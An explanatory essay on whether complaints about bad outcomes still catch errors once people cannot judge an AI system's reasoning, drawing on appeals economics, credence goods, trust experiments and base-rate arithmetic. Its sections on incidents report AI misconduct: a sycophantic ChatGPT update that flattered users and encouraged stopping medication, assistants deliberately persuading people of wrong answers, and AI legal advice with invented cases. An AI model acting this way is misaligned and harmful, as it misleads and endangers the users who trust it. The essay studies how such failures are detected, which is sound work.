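# Whether outcome complaints still catch errors when people cannot judge an AI's reasoning

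## What is an outcome complaint, and how does it correct errors?

An outcome complaint is a complaint, appeal or report based on a bad result. The person making it has not found a fault in the reasoning behind the decision, and often has no way to look for one. For example, when a bank's software refuses an applicant a loan, she cannot see which facts about her the software used, how much each one counted, or how close she came to approval. She can only say that she would have repaid the loan.

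Most people have long been unable to judge the reasoning of the surgeons, judges and tax offices that make decisions about them. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past cases, puts more people in this position. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists loans, job interviews and accusations of cheating in exams among the decisions that machine learning now influences. As AI systems become more capable than the people they decide about, showing those people the reasoning may not help much, because they could not judge it. Complaining about a result takes far less expertise. Whether such complaints still find errors is harder to say, and depends on how a complaint leads to a correction.

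### From a bad result to a changed decision

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), an influential paper in the sociology of law, describes how grievances arise in three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience was an injury. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that ten years of the work would leave them short of breath, and asbestosis became a ground for compensation only once they stopped taking it for granted. Blaming means holding somebody responsible and believing that something could be done. Claiming means asking that somebody for a remedy. A reviewer, which may be a person, body or system, then decides whether the complaint is justified. If the reviewer agrees that it is, someone still has to change the decision.

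The refused applicant knows about the decision because the bank writes to her. It is harder for her to suspect an error, since a refusal looks the same whether the software made a mistake or soundly judged that she would default. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, about states that used algorithms to make decisions about other people and then failed to tell them, explained the decisions inadequately, or gave them too little information about how to appeal. Filing a complaint can also be difficult. Many social media users who tried to appeal against the removal of their posts or accounts found no instructions for starting. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), guidance on procedure for dealing with government agencies is currently available only to people who can afford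 representation.

The losses at these stages compound. Suppose that half of the people whom the bank wrongly refuses come to suspect a mistake, that 30% of those file a complaint, and that the reviewer recognises a real mistake 60% of the time. The bank then corrects only 9 of every 100 wrongful refusals. Felstiner and colleagues hold that most of the loss comes early, because people either do not see the experience as an injury or complain only to friends and never to whoever was responsible. Their framework draws on some studies from the 1970s, but they took no measurements of their own, so the exact proportions are unknown. They also say that social position affects who gets through the early stages. If they are right, the complaints that reach a reviewer are a small and unrepresentative sample of the injuries.

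### The basic rates

A decision is wrong if it does not match the fact it was meant to track, as when a lender refuses a loan that the applicant would have repaid. The error rate, *e*, is the share of decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, *t*, is the share of wrong decisions that draw a complaint, and the false complaint rate, *f*, is the share of correct decisions that draw one. Precision is the share of complaints that are about wrong decisions.

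Suppose a bank issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong (*e* = 10%). Sixty of the 100 people wrongly refused complain (*t* = 60%), and so do 90 of the 900 correctly refused (*f* = 10%). Of the 150 complaints, 60 are about wrong decisions, so the precision is 40%. Precision depends on *e* as well as on how people behave, so most of the complaints were mistaken even though people were six times as likely to complain about a wrong refusal as about a correct one.

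Complaints departments rarely know their precision, but they can count the overturn rate, which is the share of reviewed complaints that end in a changed decision. The two are equal only if reviewers make no mistakes or their mistakes cancel out. Reviewers who dismiss real errors push the overturn rate below precision, and reviewers who give in to anyone persistent push it above.

A single figure for *e* also combines loans that a bank wrongly refused with loans that it wrongly made. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) want regulators to examine the two kinds of error separately, and to treat a strong imbalance between them as grounds for demanding more disclosure from whoever runs the system. The distinction also matters for complaints, because hardly anyone complains about getting a loan, so complaints rarely reveal the loans that a bank should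 not have made.

### Wrong about the person, or wrong on the evidence

The applicant says that she would have repaid, and the bank may answer that it judged her application properly. Both claims can be true, and much of the confusion about whether complaints "work" comes from treating them as the same claim.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be correct. A bank wants to lend only to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who will, so it estimates the probability from things it can measure, such as income and existing debts. It then sets a threshold and refuses everyone at or below it. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it matches the fact, as when the bank lends to someone who will repay or refuses someone who will not. A decision is "epistemically correct", or more plainly, correct on the evidence, if it follows from the bank's threshold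 and the true probability of repayment given the applicant's measured characteristics. By choosing a threshold, the bank also accepts some error in advance.

Their loan examples show that a decision can be justified by the evidence and still turn out wrong. A young borrower with a high salary and few debts is very likely to repay, but then she loses her job or has an accident and defaults. Approving her loan turned out to be wrong, though the evidence supported it. They also imagine an applicant who looks like a bad risk on every observable fact, but who later wins the lottery and repays the loan. Refusing the loan would have been wrong, but no reviewer could have shown this at the time without predicting the lottery win. The reverse can also happen. A bank may confuse an applicant with a namesake who has court judgments against him, and refuse a loan that its own rules would have granted.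 If the applicant would have gone bankrupt a year later anyway, the refusal was right by luck, but the evidence still didn't justify it.

Wrong decisions like the one in the lottery winner's case can be common. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose probability of repayment is above 80%. It refuses everyone whose true probability is exactly 70%, and each refusal is correct on the evidence. But seven in ten of these people would have repaid, so 70% of these refusals are wrong decisions. Even a bank with perfect records and a perfect statistical model would make all of them.

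The complainant claims that she would have repaid the loan, but the reviewer can usually check only the evidence in her file, because repayment has not happened yet and after a refusal may never happen. A reviewer who finds the file in order will reject her complaint even if she is right. To overturn the refusal, she needs something more specific than her bad result, such as a wrong entry in her record or a relevant fact that the bank left out. Such errors are hard to identify when she has seen only the refusal letter.

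### Why appeals can be a cheap way to find mistakes

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1995) explained why institutions hear complaints, which can fail in many ways, instead of simply spending the money on better first decisions. Later work has mostly built on his explanation. Extra care in first decisions costs money in every case, whereas an appeals body hears only some. If the people who appeal are mainly those hurt by a mistake, the effort goes to the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Litigants often know what the court got wrong about their own case, and a right of appeal uses that private information without anybody having to search for it.

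He later restated the argument with numbers in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003). Suppose an uncorrected error does $500,000 of harm to society, an appeal costs society $150,000, and the appeals court reverses 80% of the errors appealed. Appeals then reduce the expected cost of an error from $500,000 to $250,000, which is $150,000 for the appeal plus $100,000 for the 20% chance that the error stands. The saving depends on correct decisions not being appealed, because each of those appeals also costs $150,000 and can only make things worse.

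The cost of appealing deters litigants without a real grievance. A competent appeals court reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones, so an appeal is worth more to litigants who were wronged. If the total cost of appealing falls between what an appeal is worth to them and what it is worth to other litigants, only those who were wronged will appeal. The state can add a fee if appealing costs too little for this, or a subsidy if it costs too much.

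Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, added that the threat of an appeal can prevent errors as well as correct them, because decision-makers who expect an appeal will try to avoid it. He compares appeals with random monitoring, in which a supervisor checks decisions without knowing which ones are bad and has to pay for checks even when every decision is sound. An appeal is instead "monitoring from below by an informed party". But when only one party can appeal, as with a person claiming social security benefits, decisions that wrongly favour that party are never reviewed. The threat of an appeal also doesn't always improve first decisions. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, show in a model of criminal trials that decision-makers who fear for their reputation may take more care when appeals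 are possible, while those who mainly want the final verdict to be right may take less, because someone else will catch their mistakes.

In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, Schwartz (1995) argued that Shavell overestimated what appeals add because he let people choose whether to appeal but treated the cases reaching the first court as fixed. His more damaging objection was that Shavell's judges ignore what the decision to appeal reveals. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who understands this can infer from the appeal itself that the first decision was wrong, and reverse it without opening the file. Once people learn that appeals always succeed, everyone appeals, and judges can no longer treat an appeal as evidence of an error.

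Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, defended the assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps itself an error, for a judge to cite the fact that someone appealed as a reason for allowing the appeal. Schwartz had already objected that a rational judge has no motive to follow such a rule once an appeal has been brought. Shavell probably has the stronger argument for courts, since judges do follow rules about what may count as a reason. It is less clear that his reply applies to a bank's complaints desk, where staff can draw any conclusions they like about the sort of person who complains.

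### What happens when nobody knows who was wronged

Both sides of that exchange assume that litigants can tell whether the decision against them was a mistake, which the loan applicant cannot do. Chopard and colleagues count this among the model's "quite reasonable assumptions", and perhaps it is reasonable for a litigant who sat through the trial with a lawyer. Shavell himself lists it as a limit, because litigants who cannot recognise errors appeal fewer errors and more correct decisions. The record of American courts suggests that even litigants' appeals separate errors from correct decisions poorly. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010). Some of the failures will be real errors that the appeals court missed, and some people appeal with little chance of winning because they do not pay the court's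 costs or their opponent's. Still, if only the wronged appealed and courts recognised most errors, most appeals would succeed.

An invented example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose getting a refusal reversed is worth 100 to an applicant, and her chance of a reversal is 60% if the refusal was wrong and 10% if it was right. Filing a complaint takes money, time and trouble worth 20 in total. She files if she knows the refusal was wrong, because the expected benefit is 60, but not if she knows it was right, because the expected benefit is then only 10.

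Now suppose that nobody can tell whether their own refusal was wrong, and that 1% of refusals are. Each refused person has a 1% chance of being someone for whom filing is worth 60 and a 99% chance of being someone for whom it is worth 10, so the expected value of filing is 0.6 + 9.9 = 10.5. Nobody files if filing costs 20, and everybody files if it costs 8. No fee or subsidy can get the wronged to file while keeping the others out, because filing has the same expected value for both groups.

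For 1,000 refusals, 10 of them wrong, the results look like this:

| Can people tell? | Cost of filing | Who files | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | The 10 wronged | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Yes | 8 | All 1,000 | 6 | 99 | 103 |
| No | 20 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No | 8 | All 1,000 | 6 | 99 | 103 |

When everyone files, the review does more harm than good. It corrects 6 wrong refusals but reverses 99 correct ones, leaving the bank with about ten times as many wrong decisions as it started with. Only 1% of the complaints concern a mistake, but the overturn rate would be 10.5%, which might be taken as a sign that complaints are finding mistakes. As the second row shows, even people who know the bank treated them correctly will file if the cost of filing is low enough. Complaints therefore separate wrong refusals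 from correct ones only if the cost of filing is in the right range and people know which group they are in. Making it easier to complain doesn't meet either condition.

They do not need to be certain, however. Someone who puts the chance of a mistake at *b* values filing at 10 + 50*b*, so if filing costs 20, it becomes worthwhile once *b* passes 20%. The applicant starts at 1%. To reach 20%, she needs a sign about 25 times as common after a wrong refusal as after a correct one. In the group of 1,000, if all 10 wrongly refused people notice the sign, no more than 40 of the other 990 can notice it too. If only half of the wrongly refused people notice it, the limit falls to 20.

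The refusal alone gives an applicant no reason to suspect an error, since all 1,000 people received one. She would have to see something else, perhaps much later, in how things turned out. How much of what she doesn't know can she learn from a bad outcome?

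## Can people notice that an AI was wrong without following its reasoning?

Laypeople can sometimes tell from an outcome alone whether an expert was right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when she cannot follow their arguments. One of his answers is to look at their track records. He argued that checking a track record does not always take expertise, because a statement that a layperson cannot judge at one time can be obvious to her later. For example, in 2001 only an astronomer could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know.

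Checking a prediction gets no harder when a better astronomer makes it, which is why the argument matters for AI. Suppose a system reasons about bridges in ways that no engineer can follow, and it approves a bridge for heavy lorries. If the bridge collapses under the first lorry, anyone who sees it knows that the approval was wrong, however good the evidence for it looked. They can also trust the system less about the next bridge, which they cannot test themselves. On this view, as AI becomes more capable than people, its explanations become useless to laypeople, but their complaints about results remain as reliable as before.

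The eclipse is an unusually easy case, though. The astronomer names a day and a place, and everybody agrees on what an eclipse looks like. People can also see both kinds of mistake, since the sky can stay bright when she predicted an eclipse or go dark when she predicted none. Many decisions don't allow this. A refused loan applicant never sees what would have happened if she had got the money, and even when people do see a result, it may reveal only one kind of mistake.

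### A failed repair shows, but an unnecessary one doesn't

Economists use the term credence good for a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, built a simple model of such services that most later work uses. Each customer has either a minor problem or a major one, and knows that something is wrong but not which problem it is. An expert can find out. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. In their example, a car that won't start needs either oil or a new engine:

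| | The car needed oil | The car needed a new engine |
|---|---|---|
| **The mechanic added oil** | It runs | It doesn't run |
| **The mechanic fitted a new engine** | It runs | It runs |

A car may need oil or a new engine, and the mechanic may provide either. The customer drives away satisfied in three of these four cases. He learns what he needed and what he got only when the car still doesn't run, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment. If he needed oil and got a new engine, which they call overtreatment, the car runs perfectly and he sees no sign of a mistake. A mechanic can also add oil and bill for an engine, which is overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the common advice to ask the mechanic for the old part. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but the customer can tell whether the replacement was necessary only if he can recognise a worn part,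 which takes some of the mechanic's expertise.

In the model, the catch rate has a ceiling because drivers whose cars are overtreated have no bad result to complain about. Suppose a garage repairs 1,000 cars, half with a major problem and half with a minor one. It undertreats 50 of the cars with a major problem and overtreats 150 of those with a minor one, so it gets 200 repairs wrong. If every driver whose car still doesn't run complains, the catch rate is only 25%. The garage could stop the complaints altogether by fitting a new engine in every car, but this would raise the number of wrong repairs from 200 to 500.

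Researchers can count unnecessary services only if they know beforehand which services are needed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review several such studies. In one, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended some. In another, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour. An ordinary patient who accepted an unneeded filling would still have had healthy teeth, and a passenger new to the city would still have reached the right address, so both would have had little reason to complain. An AI system that recommended too many medical tests or too much insurance could likewise go on doing so for years while its users remained satisfied.

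### What happens when buyers notice

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the model in a laboratory with 936 students. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a seller posted prices for a cheap treatment, which cost her 2 points to provide, and an expensive one, which cost her 6. The buyer was equally likely to need either, and decided whether to trade without knowing which. A treatment was worth 10 points to him if it solved his problem and nothing otherwise. If he didn't trade, he and the seller each earned 1.6 points. Buyers saw their earnings after every round, so they always found out when a treatment had failed.

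The researchers switched four features of the market on and off in every combination, creating 16 versions. Under liability, a seller could not provide a treatment too weak for the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, she could not charge for a treatment she had not provided. In some versions buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and in some they could choose among all four sellers. In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make sellers provide the right treatment. Liability directly rules out treatments that are too weak, while verifiability should work through prices. A seller who earns the same margin on both treatments has no reason to provide the wrong one, so buyers should prefer sellers who post such prices.

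Only liability substantially improved the basic market, where buyers could neither recognise nor choose sellers. With neither rule, buyers traded 45% of the time, and sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. With verifiability alone, buyers traded 50% of the time, the undertreatment rate was 60%, and sellers posted equal-margin prices in only about 4% of cases. Liability alone raised trade to 82% and increased the gains from trade from 18% to 84% of the maximum possible.

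Buyers did react to what they noticed. In the basic market without liability, they traded in 57% of the rounds that followed a sufficient treatment, but in only 32% of those that followed a failed one. This didn't protect them much, since they earned only about 1 point a round on average and would have done better never to trade. Noticing an error helped them a lot only when a rule held the seller liable for it. Liability in the laboratory was also better than any real complaints system, because the rules made it impossible for sellers to undertreat anyone, as if every buyer with a failed repair complained for free and the reviewer always decided correctly.

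Another result from the same experiment is less encouraging. When verifiability applied, letting buyers recognise and choose their sellers cut undertreatment from 60% to 36% but raised overtreatment from 5% to 19%. About half of the buyers had each problem, so the share of all treatments that were wrong fell only from roughly 33% to 28%. Buyers could not detect overtreatment, and it rose from about 8% to 35% of the wrong treatments. The groups were fairly small (88 students in one version and 48 in the other), but the mechanism is plausible, because a seller who wants repeat customers has a much stronger reason to avoid mistakes they can see than mistakes they can't.

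### What people learn from an assistant that is always wrong

The sellers in that experiment could not argue with their customers, but an AI assistant can explain at length why its answer is right. The explanation might expose the weakness of a wrong answer, or it might persuade people to abandon a right one. Jones, Wong and colleagues report the most direct evidence, from four experiments, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

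People first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the person, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

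| Experiment | People in these conversations | Did they see the correct answers? | Switched if the assistant had been right four times | Switched if it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | 48% |

(The totals for the first two experiments include the people whose assistant was right half the time. They switched in 80% of cases with the correct answers and 88% without.)

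Four errors in a row made people trust the assistant much less if they saw the correct answers, but made no measurable difference if they didn't. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the person felt unsure about, which might have made persuasion too easy. Jones and colleagues had also run those two experiments at different times. In the third, they therefore randomly assigned who would see the answers and chose as the fifth question the one each person had most confidently got right, so the assistant had to talk people out of something they knew. The results followed the same pattern. The difference between 38% and 48% is in the opposite direction from the one expected, but it is small enough to be chance.

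The third experiment also had 217 people. As before, only some of them saw the correct answers, but everyone got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Among those who saw the answers, 25% followed a hint from a source that had been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. Among those who didn't see the answers, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn whom to trust from results alone, as Goldman argued. But conversation made wrong advice much more persuasive, even among people who had just seen the same assistant fail four times.

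The fourth experiment found that an AI's track record also affects people other than students at one university. Among 140 adults recruited online who talked to an AI, 90% switched if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right only twice. For another 123 people, who talked to a human adviser, the track record hardly mattered (51% and 45%). Everyone in this experiment saw the correct answers, so it cannot show what happens when people don't see them.

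People who never saw the answers still rejected many of the assistant's false claims. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them in 81% of the conversations in which it was right and 48% of those in which it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question they trusted it just as much as people whose assistant had been right throughout. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the terms Felstiner and colleagues use for disputes, these people disagreed with the assistant but had not yet named an injury.

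They may have been wise to hold back. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so the figure would be lower in ordinary life, but a strong feeling that an AI is mistaken still isn't enough to go on. If everyone who felt that sure had complained whenever the assistant disagreed, many complaints would have been about correct advice.

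People might do better outside the laboratory. Participants earned nothing for a correct answer, whereas someone with money or health at stake may check more carefully. The researchers also instructed the models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, to persuade, so an assistant that errs by accident might defend its mistake less skilfully. But both models are now well behind the best available, and later ones may well be more persuasive. The feedback was also far better than people usually get, because it arrived at once, came from an authority and concerned a single piece of advice. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. A failed job application can have many causes, and some historical, personal and political questions are never settled. If trust barely responds to errors when feedback is missing, people won't suspect the assistant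 over much of its everyday advice, let alone complain.

### Missing steps and lucky results

The assistants in those experiments made false statements that people could reject, but advice can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 American adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, participants could ask for advice written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly deleted a key step. The step appeared in 15% of the plans made with the advice and 30% of those made without it.

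People chose whether to ask for advice, so those who declined it may already have been better planners. Still, the plans made with advice looked better, because they covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others. A long, sensible list gives the reader little reason to look for what is missing. The result may reveal the gap later, depending on what was left out. If the advice left out booking a campsite, the campers will find out when they arrive. If it left out asking the dinner guests about allergies, the host will find out only if one of them has an allergy.

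Legal advice has the same difficulty, with more at stake. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer mentioned checking the advice against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess it while there was still time to change course. In most of the accounts, the writer mentioned no check, though some may have checked without saying so.

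Among the accounts that reported a clear result, good results outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. But people may be more likely to post about winning than losing, and Owens and colleagues could not verify the accounts. More importantly, a good result doesn't show that the advice was correct. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the law. The letter may have cited the law correctly, or the landlord may have given in because it looked as if a lawyer had written it. The tenant can't tell which, and has no reason to care until she relies on the same advice against someone who checks it.

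In these accounts, half of the 18 writers who faced a person without a lawyer reported a good result, compared with only about a quarter of the 31 who faced a person with one. Lawyers may have exposed bad advice that other opponents did not challenge, or people may hire lawyers for cases they expect to win. Either way, the result depended on the opponent as well as the advice. A user who loses to a lawyer therefore cannot easily tell whether the AI misled her or her case was weak from the start. If she complains about the AI, she may be blaming it for a loss that no adviser could have prevented.

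Some of the errors in these accounts were easy to spot because they concerned facts that someone else had already recorded. One person nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant after relying on a court address the AI had made up. A lawyer reported that GPT-4 had invented nine of the ten cases cited in a motion. People can discover that a court isn't at a given address without understanding how a language model works, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case.

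### Errors in plain view

Users of ChatGPT caught a more serious fault in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how complaints spread on social media. Users posted ChatGPT replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories, and enough users described the same problem for OpenAI to notice.

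The company had missed the fault before release, and other feedback from users had probably contributed to it. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The ratings and the complaints conflicted because people gave them in different situations. Someone who has just read a flattering reply tends to like it, so the person receiving bad advice is not always the one best placed to notice it. The same reply looks alarming to a stranger who sees it posted online, or to a user who has deliberately typed something foolish to see whether the model will object. Dai and colleagues found many posts from users who had run such tests.

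Dai and colleagues also say this fault was easier to catch than most because it seemed to affect everyone who used ChatGPT, and examples of it were often funny or shocking, so people shared them. Examples of a fault that harmed a small group in an undramatic way would not have spread like this, and each person who met it might have thought it was a one-off. Finding such faults would require some way of pooling reports.

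Driverless cars make mistakes in front of people who never chose to use them. In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless taxi from Waymo, an Alphabet company, make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it but found no driver to ticket. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The school district counted 19 cases between the start of the school year and late November 2025. Five happened in November, after Waymo had said that new software would solve the problem, and in December the company announced a recall. The recordings showed both the original error and the failure of the first fix, and nobody watching them had to know how the software recognised a bus.

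A driverless car passing a stopped school bus is close to Goldman's eclipse example. Every parent knows the law, the camera records the breach as it happens, and no human driver shares the blame. The complaints about GPT-4o had most of the same advantages. Users could see without medical training that a chatbot should not cheer someone on for giving up medication. The replies appeared within seconds, and users who had known the model's behaviour a week earlier could tell that something had changed.

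Errors are much harder to notice when any of these is missing. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the correct answer on the screen was the standard, and without it people kept trusting an assistant whose claims they had rejected. Legal letters have a visible result, but too many things besides the advice could have caused it. Delay is a further problem with AI because companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment. Someone who discovers in 20 years that an assistant gave her poor pension advice will be complaining about a system that nobody has used for most of that time.

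Bystanders see only some of a self-driving car's errors, even though the road is about as good a place as any to notice them. They notice a car that drives past a school bus, but hardly anyone will report one that waits ten seconds too long at every junction. If a company corrects only the errors that people report, its cars will tend to become too cautious, just as the garage could prevent complaints by selling every customer a new engine.

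## What happens to complaints when almost every decision is correct?

A more capable AI system should make fewer wrong decisions. A larger share of complaints will then be mistaken, even if people go on complaining as before.

Out of *N* decisions, *eN* are wrong. People complain about a share *t* of these, which makes *etN* complaints about wrong decisions. The other (1 − *e*)*N* decisions are correct, and people complain about a share *f* of these, which makes (1 − *e*)*fN* complaints about correct ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

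precision = *et* / (*et* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions, and people complain about 20% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones.

| Error rate | Wrong decisions | Complaints about wrong decisions | Complaints about correct decisions | Precision | Wrong decisions without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 53% | 80,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 19,800 | 9% | 8,000 |
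| 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 19,980 | 1% | 800 |

Most decisions were correct to begin with, so the number of complaints about correct decisions hardly changes, but complaints about wrong decisions fall a hundredfold. To keep precision at 50% when the error rate is 0.1%, people would have to be 999 times as likely to complain about a wrong decision as about a correct one. If they still complained about 20% of wrong decisions, they could complain about only one correct decision in 5,000.

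Alarms that detect break-ins to computer systems have the same problem. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that because break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful such an alarm can be. Engineers can adjust an alarm, but a company has much less control over who believes it has wronged them.

The rates in the table are invented, and real complainants may be better judges than it assumes. According to the European Commission, online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. If only 1% of the platforms' decisions were wrong and their reviewers made no mistakes, users must have been about 42 times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a correct one. This is possible, since users can compare their own posts with the platform's rules.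 The error rate may also have been well above 1%.

Most other appeals fail. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company, which makes the AI model Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the previous half-year, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. Appeals came to roughly 3.5% of bans in both periods, so the tripling of the overturn rate may reflect more mistaken bans, more generous reviewers or a change in who appealed.

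### When a bad result is probably bad luck

When errors are rarer, a bad result is also weaker evidence that the decision was wrong, so an affected person needs a stronger sign of error before complaining. In the earlier example of filing costs, a complaint was worth making only if the chance of an error was at least 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If 10% of decisions are wrong, she starts at odds of 1 to 9, so she needs a sign that is at least 2.25 times as likely after a wrong decision as after a correct one. That figure rises to about 25 at an error rate of 1%, as in the earlier example, and to about 250 at 0.1%.

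Few bad outcomes are that informative. Suppose an AI system sends patients with back pain to either surgery or physiotherapy. A year later, 90% of those it wrongly sent to physiotherapy are still in pain, but so are 40% of those it rightly sent there, because backs don't always heal. Pain is therefore 2.25 times as likely after a wrong decision. If the system is wrong about 10% of its physiotherapy patients, a patient still in pain has a 20% chance of having been sent there wrongly, which is just enough to justify a complaint. If it is wrong about 1%, a patient in the same amount of pain has about a 2% chance, and if it is wrong about 0.1%, the chance is about 0.2%.

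If patients knew the error rate and reasoned this way, they would all stop complaining once the system became good enough, including those who had received a wrong decision. If they didn't know it, they might complain as often as before, and at an error rate of 1% about 98% of their complaints would be mistaken. Real patients will probably do some of both. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen an assistant give four right answers usually deferred to it when it disagreed with them. But AI that makes complaints easier to write makes it worthwhile to complain even when an error is less likely.

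Some outcomes remain clear evidence of an error however rare errors become, because correct decisions never produce them. For example, people could confidently report a driverless car for passing a stopped school bus even if it happened only once a year. Pain and debt become weaker evidence as errors get rarer, because they often follow correct decisions too.

### What a queue of unfounded complaints does to reviewers

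In the million-decision example, about half of the complaints that reach a reviewer are justified when the error rate is 10%, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.1%. In a 2005 psychology experiment, Wolfe and colleagues tested almost exactly this change by having people search images for a target and varying how often one was there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

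People might miss rare targets because they get worse at telling them apart from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two explanations. Rarity made people demand much more evidence but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets apart. This shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. The true shift is probably smaller than the reported average. Smaller studies found larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

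If complaint reviewers behave in the same way, they will reject more justified complaints even if they remain as diligent and skilled as before, so training them to recognise errors may not help much. Their strictness is partly sensible, because a reviewer who knows that 99 in 100 complaints are unfounded should want stronger evidence than one who expects half to be justified.

The effect may be smaller at a complaints desk, because a reviewer usually has minutes or days rather than seconds and knows from the complaint which decision to check. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where the task was fairly easy, even novices didn't miss more targets when targets were rare. Reviewers may likewise keep catching obvious errors, such as a wrong date of birth, when errors are rare.

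The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right, but complaint reviewers seldom find out. *When experience does not promote expertise*, on security staff who miss rare fake IDs, points out that nobody could give such feedback at a real checkpoint, because if the truth were already known, no human screener would be needed.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback determines which way people shift. However, the reversal may be weak in more realistic tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin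 lesions, people without feedback shifted the same way as in the dot study, but only slightly, and the change may have been due to chance.

Evidence from real workplaces again suggests that people miss rare errors. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a hospital where researchers slipped 50 images with cancer and 50 without into nine months of ordinary breast screening. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among the professionals who miss more targets when targets are rare, though they seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

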